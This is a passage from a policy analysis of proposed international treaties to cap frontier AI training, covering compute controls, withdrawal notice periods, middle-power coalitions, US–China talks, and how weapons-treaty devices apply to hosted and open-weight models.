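Under Scher and colleagues' draft, members would normally refuse to sell non-members AI chips or the machines that make them. Sales of other advanced chips to non-members, including those in phones and laptops, would need the technical body's authorisation. Companies in non-member states could still rent AI chips in member states over the internet, under monitoring, though the commentary suggests members could ban this too.

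MIRI also proposes banning imports of AI services from non-members, partly so that companies in those countries could not undercut competitors that have to pay for safety and inspections. Such a ban could cut people in member states off from a hosted model they already use if its developer is based in a non-member state, regardless of when the model was trained. Countries that joined would get access to computing for approved purposes, and poorer ones would get help with the costs.

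These restrictions could be more effective than those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which mostly covered goods that countries could do without. AI chips are valuable, few companies can make them, and they wear out or become obsolete. But the restrictions would work only if the main suppliers joined. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that the United States and China could plausibly build an agreement by each bringing in its allies. It warns that this will become harder if more countries develop advanced AI or if fewer countries align with either power.

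Other countries would also have reasons to hesitate. The United States and China would be the only initial members of the draft's governing council, each with a veto. Amendments would take effect when the council agreed on them, and other members could only make recommendations. The *Convention on Cluster Munitions*, by contrast, binds a party to an amendment only if the party accepts it.

The draft also allows members to use force. If there were credible evidence that any state was trying to build superintelligence, they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. Except in emergencies, they would have to try measures such as sanctions first. Other members would promise not to retaliate against the attacker. Scher and colleagues think that open rules would deter states and reduce abuse. *The Closing Window* notes that leaders might be unwilling to commit to military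 action, but argues that those worried enough to restrain their own AI would probably be worried enough to enforce the limits on others.

The draft's legal basis is weak. It relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs", but training a model is not obviously an armed attack. A non-member would also keep all its Charter rights, including self-defence, whatever the members had promised one another.

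Non-member states could do damage without building superintelligence themselves. MIRI points out that researchers could move to these states, members could hide projects in them, and scientists there could find ways to train powerful models with fewer chips. MIRI expects that a state with few chips would need many years to make up for the shortage through research. This seems reasonable for a small country, but much less so for China or the United States.

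A member leaving the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice. In that time it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making machines, until it could no longer run models above the agreement's limits. It would therefore lose the use of older models that the remaining members could keep. The five countries that left the Mine Ban Treaty had no such obligations. A government leaving to build superintelligence would have little reason to cooperate. Scher and colleagues admit that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

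### A five-year term and four months' notice

Finke plans for a less cooperative world. He assumes that the NATO countries and China sign an agreement to cap training compute, that some states with smaller AI programmes stay out, and that members cannot shut down one another's chips. He also expects people to remain free to use models at least as powerful as today's.

Those models would then provide some evidence about whether to raise the cap. Governments could track the harm these models cause, using records such as a database that counted 370 AI incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. Finke considers a lack of incidents weak evidence because it would not show that more powerful models were safe. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could also cause incidents on purpose.

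He recommends that the agreement last five years. Members would use that time to set up an organisation that would propose conditions for raising the cap. The conditions would have to address AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If members could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Finke reviewed treaties on nuclear weapons, warships, biological weapons and the environment, and found none that specified conditions for ending the whole treaty.

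A fixed term may make governments more willing to join, because the commitment is not permanent. But it gives an advantage to any member that wants to resume development, since that member could refuse every proposed condition and then refuse an extension. Companies that expected the cap to end could use the final year to prepare for large training runs.

Finke bases his four-month withdrawal notice on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. Suppose a non-member obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre to house them. If members detected this and gave notice immediately, they would be free to start larger training runs by the time the non-member's data centre was ready. With 12 months' notice, the cap could bind them for another eight months.

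The estimate assumes that members notice the construction immediately; if they took two months to notice, they would have two months less to respond. But the rival would still have to train its model after finishing the data centre, so members would have a little more time than estimated. The fastest timetable for a planned gigawatt-scale data centre was also 12 months, although Finke warns that construction could become quicker.

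Finke's four-month notice period and the 12 months in Scher and colleagues' draft reflect different expectations about chip controls. If members could keep chips away from outsiders, the rival in Finke's example would have none to put in its data centre, and a long notice period would be safe. Finke would leave out the right to withdraw if no outside state had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

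### A coalition of middle powers

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that middle powers have little chance of winning a race to superintelligence, and that none of them can do much alone to make a superpower stop. Some may therefore ally themselves with the United States or China and hope that their ally wins, keeps control of its AI and respects their independence. The paper calls this the "Vassal's Wager".

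A follow-up proposal from 2025 calls for a coalition of middle powers. The agreement would take effect once members had at least 20% of both the world's economic output and its population. The European Union and India together would roughly meet both conditions. Members would accept verification of the kind in Scher and colleagues' draft. They would also restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from non-members.

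The coalition would announce in advance which kinds of AI research it considered too dangerous and how it would respond to each. Penalties would begin with tighter export controls, then move to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members would treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right to self-defence. They would impose each penalty jointly, so that a superpower's retaliation would not fall on one country alone.

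As the coalition grew, the United States and China would lose more customers and suppliers by staying outside. If one of them joined, the other would face pressure from its main rival as well. The organisers of the mine ban also started without the great powers, after leaving a forum where those powers had a veto, but they relied mostly on stigma to influence outsiders.

This proposal could affect deployed models sooner than any of the others. Import restrictions could cut members off from American and Chinese hosted models that their businesses and citizens already use, but open-weight models that people had already downloaded would keep working.

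The plan's main weakness is that the superpowers might accept the losses. A government that expected superintelligence within two to five years could decide that a decisive advantage was worth a few years of economic damage. The United States could also pressure members one at a time, before the coalition was large enough to protect them. South Korea and Taiwan would be particularly valuable members because of their chip industries, but both depend on American military support.

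Supporters suggest heavy penalties for members that give in. They also argue that governments would hold firm if they believed that superintelligence threatened their countries' survival, or that even a successful American project would leave them powerless. Supporters may be right, but few governments seem to believe either yet. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that middle powers' existing bans mostly concern how people use AI, not what a model can do. In the EU, Brazil, Britain and Taiwan, all but one of the bans concern manipulation, children's safety, or human rights and justice. Negotiators would find few national rules to build on for the most severe dangers.

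Forethought, a research organisation, recommends instead that democracies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea use their leverage over the United States, which it argues needs other countries' help to beat China. Allies could start bargaining at once, without a coalition. But their help would probably speed up American AI development, and the strategy does not depend on limiting any model.

### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

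Governments have agreed to much less than the researchers propose. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The proposal left out American export controls on chips.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that week. Their summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). But both governments announced that they would hold a dialogue on AI in November and set up a channel for incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

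The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The White House says both countries agreed to use the term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Chinese announcement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still refers to "AI". Neither government's statement includes a promise to limit superintelligence or any other kind of model.

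In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep humans in charge of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, the talks had not yet taken place. Public statements did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It was also unclear which incidents would count.

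An assessment before deployment would not cover models that companies have already released. The incident channel could, since Bessent wants each side to be able to warn the other quickly about serious incidents involving its own models. But a warning would not oblige the country that sent it to withdraw the model.

The channel could still be a first step towards a stricter agreement. Scher and colleagues include secure communication between American and Chinese officials in the early stages of their plan, well before limits on training. The later stages depend on each country letting the other monitor its chips, and the two governments have not announced any talks on such monitoring.

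### The White House accord and autonomous weapons

On 29 September 2026, three days after the summit results appeared, AI companies and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments rather than a treaty. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. These steps do not require a company to withdraw a model already in use, even if auditors find problems with it.

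Negotiations on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person deciding to, have involved many more countries. Governments meeting in Geneva agreed on 21 November, after 13 years of discussion, to start developing international rules. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to write a text. Governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

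These talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus and produced Amended Protocol II on landmines. The United States, Russia and China all belong to it, so they will help write the rules, but each can also block a text. Any rules would probably apply to weapons and how armies use them, not to AI models in general. An army might then have to remove a model from a drone while the same model stayed available to everyone else.

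## Applying the treaty devices to deployed AI models

Negotiators designed cut-off dates, phase-outs and exemptions for weapons that stay in place and do not improve after manufacture. AI models differ in both respects. The effect of each treaty device also depends on whether the model is hosted or open-weight.

### Copies, upgrades and the few companies in the lead

The strongest open-weight model in early December 2026 is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It has 3 trillion weights, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). At two bytes per weight, a copy takes up about six terabytes, and storing it costs almost nothing compared with training the model. Moonshot first offered the model as a hosted service on 23 October and promised to release the weights by 4 November, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026).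 It released them on time. Moonshot could have switched the model off while it was only a hosted service, but nobody can recall the weights now that they are public.

Some downloadable models can already do serious harm. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) tested GLM 5.3, another Chinese open-weight model, on security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model produced working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each. A model needs to run and test code to do this, so the danger comes partly from the tools people connect to it.

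Developers can also make an old model much better by training it further, as with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is based on the July 2026 model Kimi K3. *Aufholjagd* (Schock, 2026) reports that K3 scored 44 and K3.1 Pro 55 on an index run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The leading model at the time, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58.

DeepSeek did something similar in January 2025, when it released R1, a model it had built by further training V3, which it had released less than a month earlier. The research group Epoch AI puts V3 at 133 and R1 at 140 on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The leading models have gained about 14 points a year on that index since September 2024, so the extra training added as many points as they gain in nearly six months.

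Using more computing power on each answer also improves results without changing the model's weights. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of its models that do this. GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March 2026, scored about the same on Epoch AI's index as the standard GPT-5.5 seven weeks later, although the margins of error are two or three points either way. The draft by Scher and colleagues defines training as computation that changes a model's weights, so its limits on training would not cover new tools or longer running times.

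Between September 2024 and June 2026, three companies set all 13 of the record scores that Epoch AI lists for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI set ten, Google DeepMind two and Anthropic one. Computing power is also concentrated. The United States has received 72% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10%, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. An agreement on frontier training could therefore start with a handful of companies, but it would have to cover more, because others reach the same scores within months.

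### How far open-weight and Chinese models trail

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each leading open-weight model's score and found the first day a publicly available closed model had matched it. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, made a similar comparison for cybersecurity in October 2026. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks, including private ones whose questions outsiders cannot see.

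| Who trails the leading closed models | By how much | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese), 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, 3 December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |
| Best open-weight model on cybersecurity, GLM 5.3 (Chinese), October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Best open-weight models, average since January 2026 | 4 months, or 8 index points | Epoch AI |
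| Open-weight models on public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Open-weight models on private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Chinese models, average since 2023 | 7 months, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |

Three months is probably a low estimate of the lag. Open-weight models do worse on private tests, perhaps because developers prepare their models for the public ones. Raschka points out that the leading laboratories may also have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models. The lag also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind by December, only because 29 days had passed.

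Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, by contrast, concluded that the gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model leading by 2.7% in March, according to Business Today (2026). But a small difference in scores can represent months of work. On the scale Raschka used, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, a gap of about 8%.

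### A freeze with one state outside

Suppose the members of an agreement freeze their models at today's level while one capable state stays out and keeps training. How long the members would stay ahead depends on the following assumptions:

- **Members:** they make no progress at all during the freeze.
- **Lag:** the holdout state is seven months behind, the average for Chinese models since 2023 and the figure that Finke uses for China. At 14 points a year, that is a gap of about 8.2 points.
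- **Fast progress:** the holdout gains 14 points a year, as the leaders have.
- **Slow progress:** the holdout gains 6 points a year. Epoch AI reports this rate for models without step-by-step reasoning. Here it simply stands for a state that is short of chips or ideas.
- **Restarting:** once free of the agreement, members need three months to train and test a better model. This is a guess, and probably an optimistic one.

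The time to catch up is the gap divided by the holdout's rate of progress:

fast: 8.2 ÷ 14 = 0.58 years, or 7 months

slow: 8.2 ÷ 6 = 1.4 years, or about 16 months

| | Fast progress | Slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| Holdout draws level | Month 7 | Month 16 |
| Latest date for four months' notice, if members want to be free to train by then | Month 3 | Month 12 |
| Latest date for four months' notice, if members want a better model by then | The first day of the freeze | Month 9 |
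| Latest date for 12 months' notice, if members want to be free to train by then | Too late from the start | Month 4 |

With fast progress, a four-month notice period is barely short enough. Members would have to give notice on the day the freeze began to have a better model ready when the holdout caught up. If the lag were only three months, as Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests, the holdout would catch up a month before the notice period ended. Members would also have to know how good the holdout's unreleased models were.

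Some of the assumptions overstate how fast the holdout would catch up. The leaders have recently gained more than 14 points a year. GPT-5.5 Pro scored about 162 in April 2026 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, so a seven-month lag may now be closer to 12 points than 8, which would make both catch-up times about 50% longer. Finke points out that a limit on training compute does not stop progress, because data and methods keep improving. If members still gained 3 points a year, the holdout would need about 9 months to catch up at the fast rate or 33 at the slow one.

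How quickly China would progress during a freeze depends partly on how much its companies rely on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. American companies and agencies accuse Chinese developers of distillation, and if those developers rely on it heavily, freezing the American models would slow them down as well. The Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) replies that Moonshot produced K3.1 Pro after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation, and that Moonshot credits its own technical innovations for K3's performance. This is only weak evidence against heavy reliance, because Moonshot could have collected the outputs earlier, and K3.1 Pro's improvement came from later training, where distillation is particularly useful.

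Who holds out matters more than any of these rates. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would buy about six months before a Chinese company caught up, but that a pause by both countries would probably last a couple of years before anyone else did. Finke assumes that China has joined, in which case four months' notice of withdrawal seems ample. That is already short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements he cites. A shorter period would help members respond to a holdout but also make it easier for any member to leave for its own advantage.

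If the holdout published its model weights, the freeze would also weaken within member states. Once the holdout's models surpassed the members' models, people in those states could download a better model than their own companies were allowed to build.

### Six devices, two kinds of model

| Device | Precedent | Effect on a hosted model | Effect on an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off date | The Non-Proliferation Treaty's 1967 date | It stays in service, but members could still agree to withdraw it later | It legalises copies that nobody could have recalled |
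| Timed phase-out | Stockpile deadlines for mines and chemical weapons | The provider ends access by the deadline | Commercial hosts stop, but private copies keep running |
| Technical exclusion | The cluster munition ban's five criteria | Safeguards on the provider's servers can count | Only features that users cannot remove can count |
| Exemption by place or military use | The American request for Korea, the EU AI Act's military exclusion | The provider can limit who has access | Military and civilian copies are identical, and anyone can move them |
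| Permission to work with non-members | Article 21 of the cluster munition ban | Members may use or host a non-member's model | Members may download and adapt it |
| Trade conditions | The Chemical Weapons Convention's export bans | Members can block sales and payments | Members can limit only the chips needed to run it |

### Cut-off dates

If an agreement sets a future cut-off date, as Scher and colleagues' draft does, companies could rush to finish large training runs before it. Negotiators could discourage this by publishing a cut-off date that has already passed, as in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A company that rushed during the talks would then risk finishing after the cut-off.

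Inspectors could use digital fingerprints to stop companies from passing off new private models as old ones. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Each developer would submit the fingerprints of its existing models by the cut-off date, without revealing the weights, and inspectors would treat any other model as new. A company might respond by registering dozens of half-trained models to finish later, so the exemption should cover only models that already had customers on that date.

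Moonshot's twelve-day switch points to a less obvious loophole. If an agreement protected every older model, a company could keep one as a hosted service for years and then publish its weights, after which the other members could no longer get it withdrawn. The agreement therefore needs a separate rule against publishing the weights of protected models.

The hardest part is limiting upgrades. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP in total and V3 took 3.4 × 10^24, so upgrading V3 to R1 took about 6 × 10^23. That is six times what Scher and colleagues would allow for further training of an older model. But if the threefold yearly gain in training efficiency also applied to upgrades, the same improvement would take about 7 × 10^22 FLOP after two years, which is within their limit. Members would have to lower the limit regularly or, as the draft also proposes, restrict research that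 makes training more efficient.

### Phase-outs and extensions

The Mine Ban Treaty bans use at once and gives members four years to destroy their stockpiles. The same order suits a hosted model well, because its provider can stop serving it on the first day and delete the stored weights later. If the provider secretly kept a copy and brought the service back, customers would notice.

Requests for more time would come from providers and their largest customers. Mines had few defenders outside the armed forces, whereas a hospital or bank that had built its software on a model could make a sympathetic case for another year. A government might support the request because its own ministries used the model. The parties to the mine ban have approved extensions for states whose own figures cast doubt on whether they could meet the new deadline, and AI regulators would face much stronger commercial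 pressure.

Interim targets like those for chemical weapons would help. An agreement could require a provider to refuse new customers within a month, switch off the most dangerous functions within three months and end all access within a year. An extension should cover only named customers who have submitted a plan for replacing the model. The agreement should also forbid further training from the first day, or the provider could use the phase-out period to improve the model.

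Regulators could order cloud companies to stop hosting an open-weight model, which would make it more expensive to use on a large scale. But setting a deadline would not remove GLM 5.3 from the computers of people who want to attack browsers. Software companies could protect users better by shortening the time between publishing a security fix and delivering it, because the attacks in Lee's test depended on that delay.

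### Technical exclusions

An AI agreement could exempt models that pose little danger, as the cluster munition ban exempts certain anti-tank weapons. The simplest criterion is training compute, but a compute limit goes out of date quickly. With the threefold yearly gain in efficiency, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP in two years would be about as capable as one trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP today. Developers could also stay just under the limit and make up the difference by using more compute at run time.

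Test results measure danger more directly but, like Slovakia's proposed 1% limit on duds, they depend on who runs the test. The open-weight gap is about twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones, so a developer that could choose the test might easily get its model under the limit. Governments should keep the test questions secret and have someone other than the developer run the test.

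The Dublin negotiators of the cluster munition ban made their exclusion hard to exploit by requiring a weapon to meet five criteria at once. An AI agreement could similarly exclude a model only if it stays under a compute limit, passes independent tests and remains hosted. The provider of a hosted model can monitor requests and cut off abusers, whereas users of an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. A hosted model resembles a non-persistent mine in that its maker can arrange for it to stop working. The exclusion should expire after a year or two unless members renew it. It should also require reports on how exempt models behave in use, which the cluster munition ban does not require for the weapons it excludes.

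### Exemptions for places and armed forces

A mine laid in the Korean demilitarised zone stays there, which was the main humanitarian argument for exempting it. An exempt data centre can serve users anywhere, and someone can copy a model trained there to another country in hours.

Defence ministries and their contractors have the most to gain from such an exemption. A company could train a general-purpose model at an exempt military site under a defence contract and later sell it to civilians. The EU AI Act limits this by exempting only systems with an exclusively military or security purpose. An international agreement could go further by exempting the use of models at military sites but not their training. It could also apply the ordinary rules to any model that leaves the site. Members would still need to know how many chips each site had.

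Scher and colleagues propose that sensitive sites such as military data centres get lighter checks instead of an exemption, with more automated monitoring and fewer visits by foreign inspectors. They acknowledge that other members might find this unfair. Lighter checks would still be much better than a full exemption, because the chips would remain within the system, but they depend on monitoring technology that governments do not yet trust.

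### Working with non-members

If Britain joined an agreement and the United States did not, British officers in a joint headquarters might have to use American planning software that ran on a model above the members' limit. A strict ban on assistance would make this illegal, so Britain might refuse to join, as several American allies threatened to do in Dublin.

A clause as loosely worded as Article 21 would create the opposite problem. American companies could ask British data centres to run or even train models that British companies were forbidden to build, and Britain could describe this as cooperation with an ally. The disputes over American depots and the shipments through Germany arose because the Dublin text did not mention storage or transit. An AI agreement should explicitly cover the equivalents, storing a non-member's weights and supplying it with computing power. It could allow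 soldiers to use an ally's model in joint operations while forbidding members to host or help train it. Scher and colleagues' draft already forbids members to fund, host or teach prohibited research.

Open-weight models from non-member states need their own rule, because companies in member states can download them without the developer's cooperation. Members could apply their limits on further training to any model their companies modify, wherever it came from.

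### Trade conditions

Restricting chips would put more pressure on a holdout than restricting models. Bogaart and colleagues report that new AI computing capacity doubles every nine months. If the world's total stock grew at the same pace, a state with 10% of it that received no more chips would have 5% after nine months and 2.5% after eighteen. It could still train models on its existing chips, but it would fall behind everyone who was still buying. China makes some of its own chips, which would soften the effect.

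Smugglers would try to evade the restrictions, as would companies that rent computing power in member states through intermediaries. Cloud providers should therefore have to identify the real customer behind any large rental. The restrictions would also need to start sooner than those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gave outsiders three years before its main export ban began. In the freeze example, a holdout would catch up in less than half that time, even at the slow rate.

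Import bans would hurt the members' own businesses. According to Willison, Moonshot charges about half as much for Kimi K3.1 Pro as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5.5, so companies in member states would have good reason to look for a way around a ban. If a model is open-weight, a local firm could download the weights and sell access, so a ban would have to cover the model no matter who hosts it, not just the foreign service.

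### Whether weapons treaties are a useful guide at all

A sceptic could accept all of these drafting improvements and still reject the comparison with weapons. The mine ban does some good even without Russia, because each mine that a member does not lay is one fewer that could injure someone. But if the danger is superintelligence, one successful project outside the agreement could undo everyone else's restraint. AI models can also be downloaded, unlike landmines. And the weapons bans worked best for weapons that armies could do without, whereas businesses throughout the economy want better AI and governments may see a lead in it as decisive.

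Treaty provisions for destroying stockpiles largely do not carry over to deployed AI models. The mine ban's greatest practical success was the destruction of 55 million stored mines, but nothing comparable can be done about model weights that people have already downloaded.

But that argument applies much less to chips and hosted models, because inspectors can count chips and governments know who the main providers are. The nuclear and chemical treaties are closer precedents here than the mine ban, because they combine inspections with controls on goods that also have civilian uses. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has also been worth having without every nuclear-armed state as a member, even though a single nuclear attack could kill millions.

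*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that arms control shows even rivals can cooperate against extreme dangers they share. It proposes ways to check any use of thousands of AI chips over several months, a scale that covers frontier training but not someone running a downloaded model on a few machines. Governments could start fairly soon with interviews, intelligence and whistleblower protection. The technical checks rely on features inside the chips or on devices attached to them, and states could probably evade these checks until researchers solve several open problems.

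An agreement with holdouts could also be worthwhile if its purpose was to gain time. If the United States and China both joined, members might gain a couple of years for safety research before anyone else caught up, judging by Scher and colleagues' estimate. If either stayed out, members might have only months, and better drafting would add little time.
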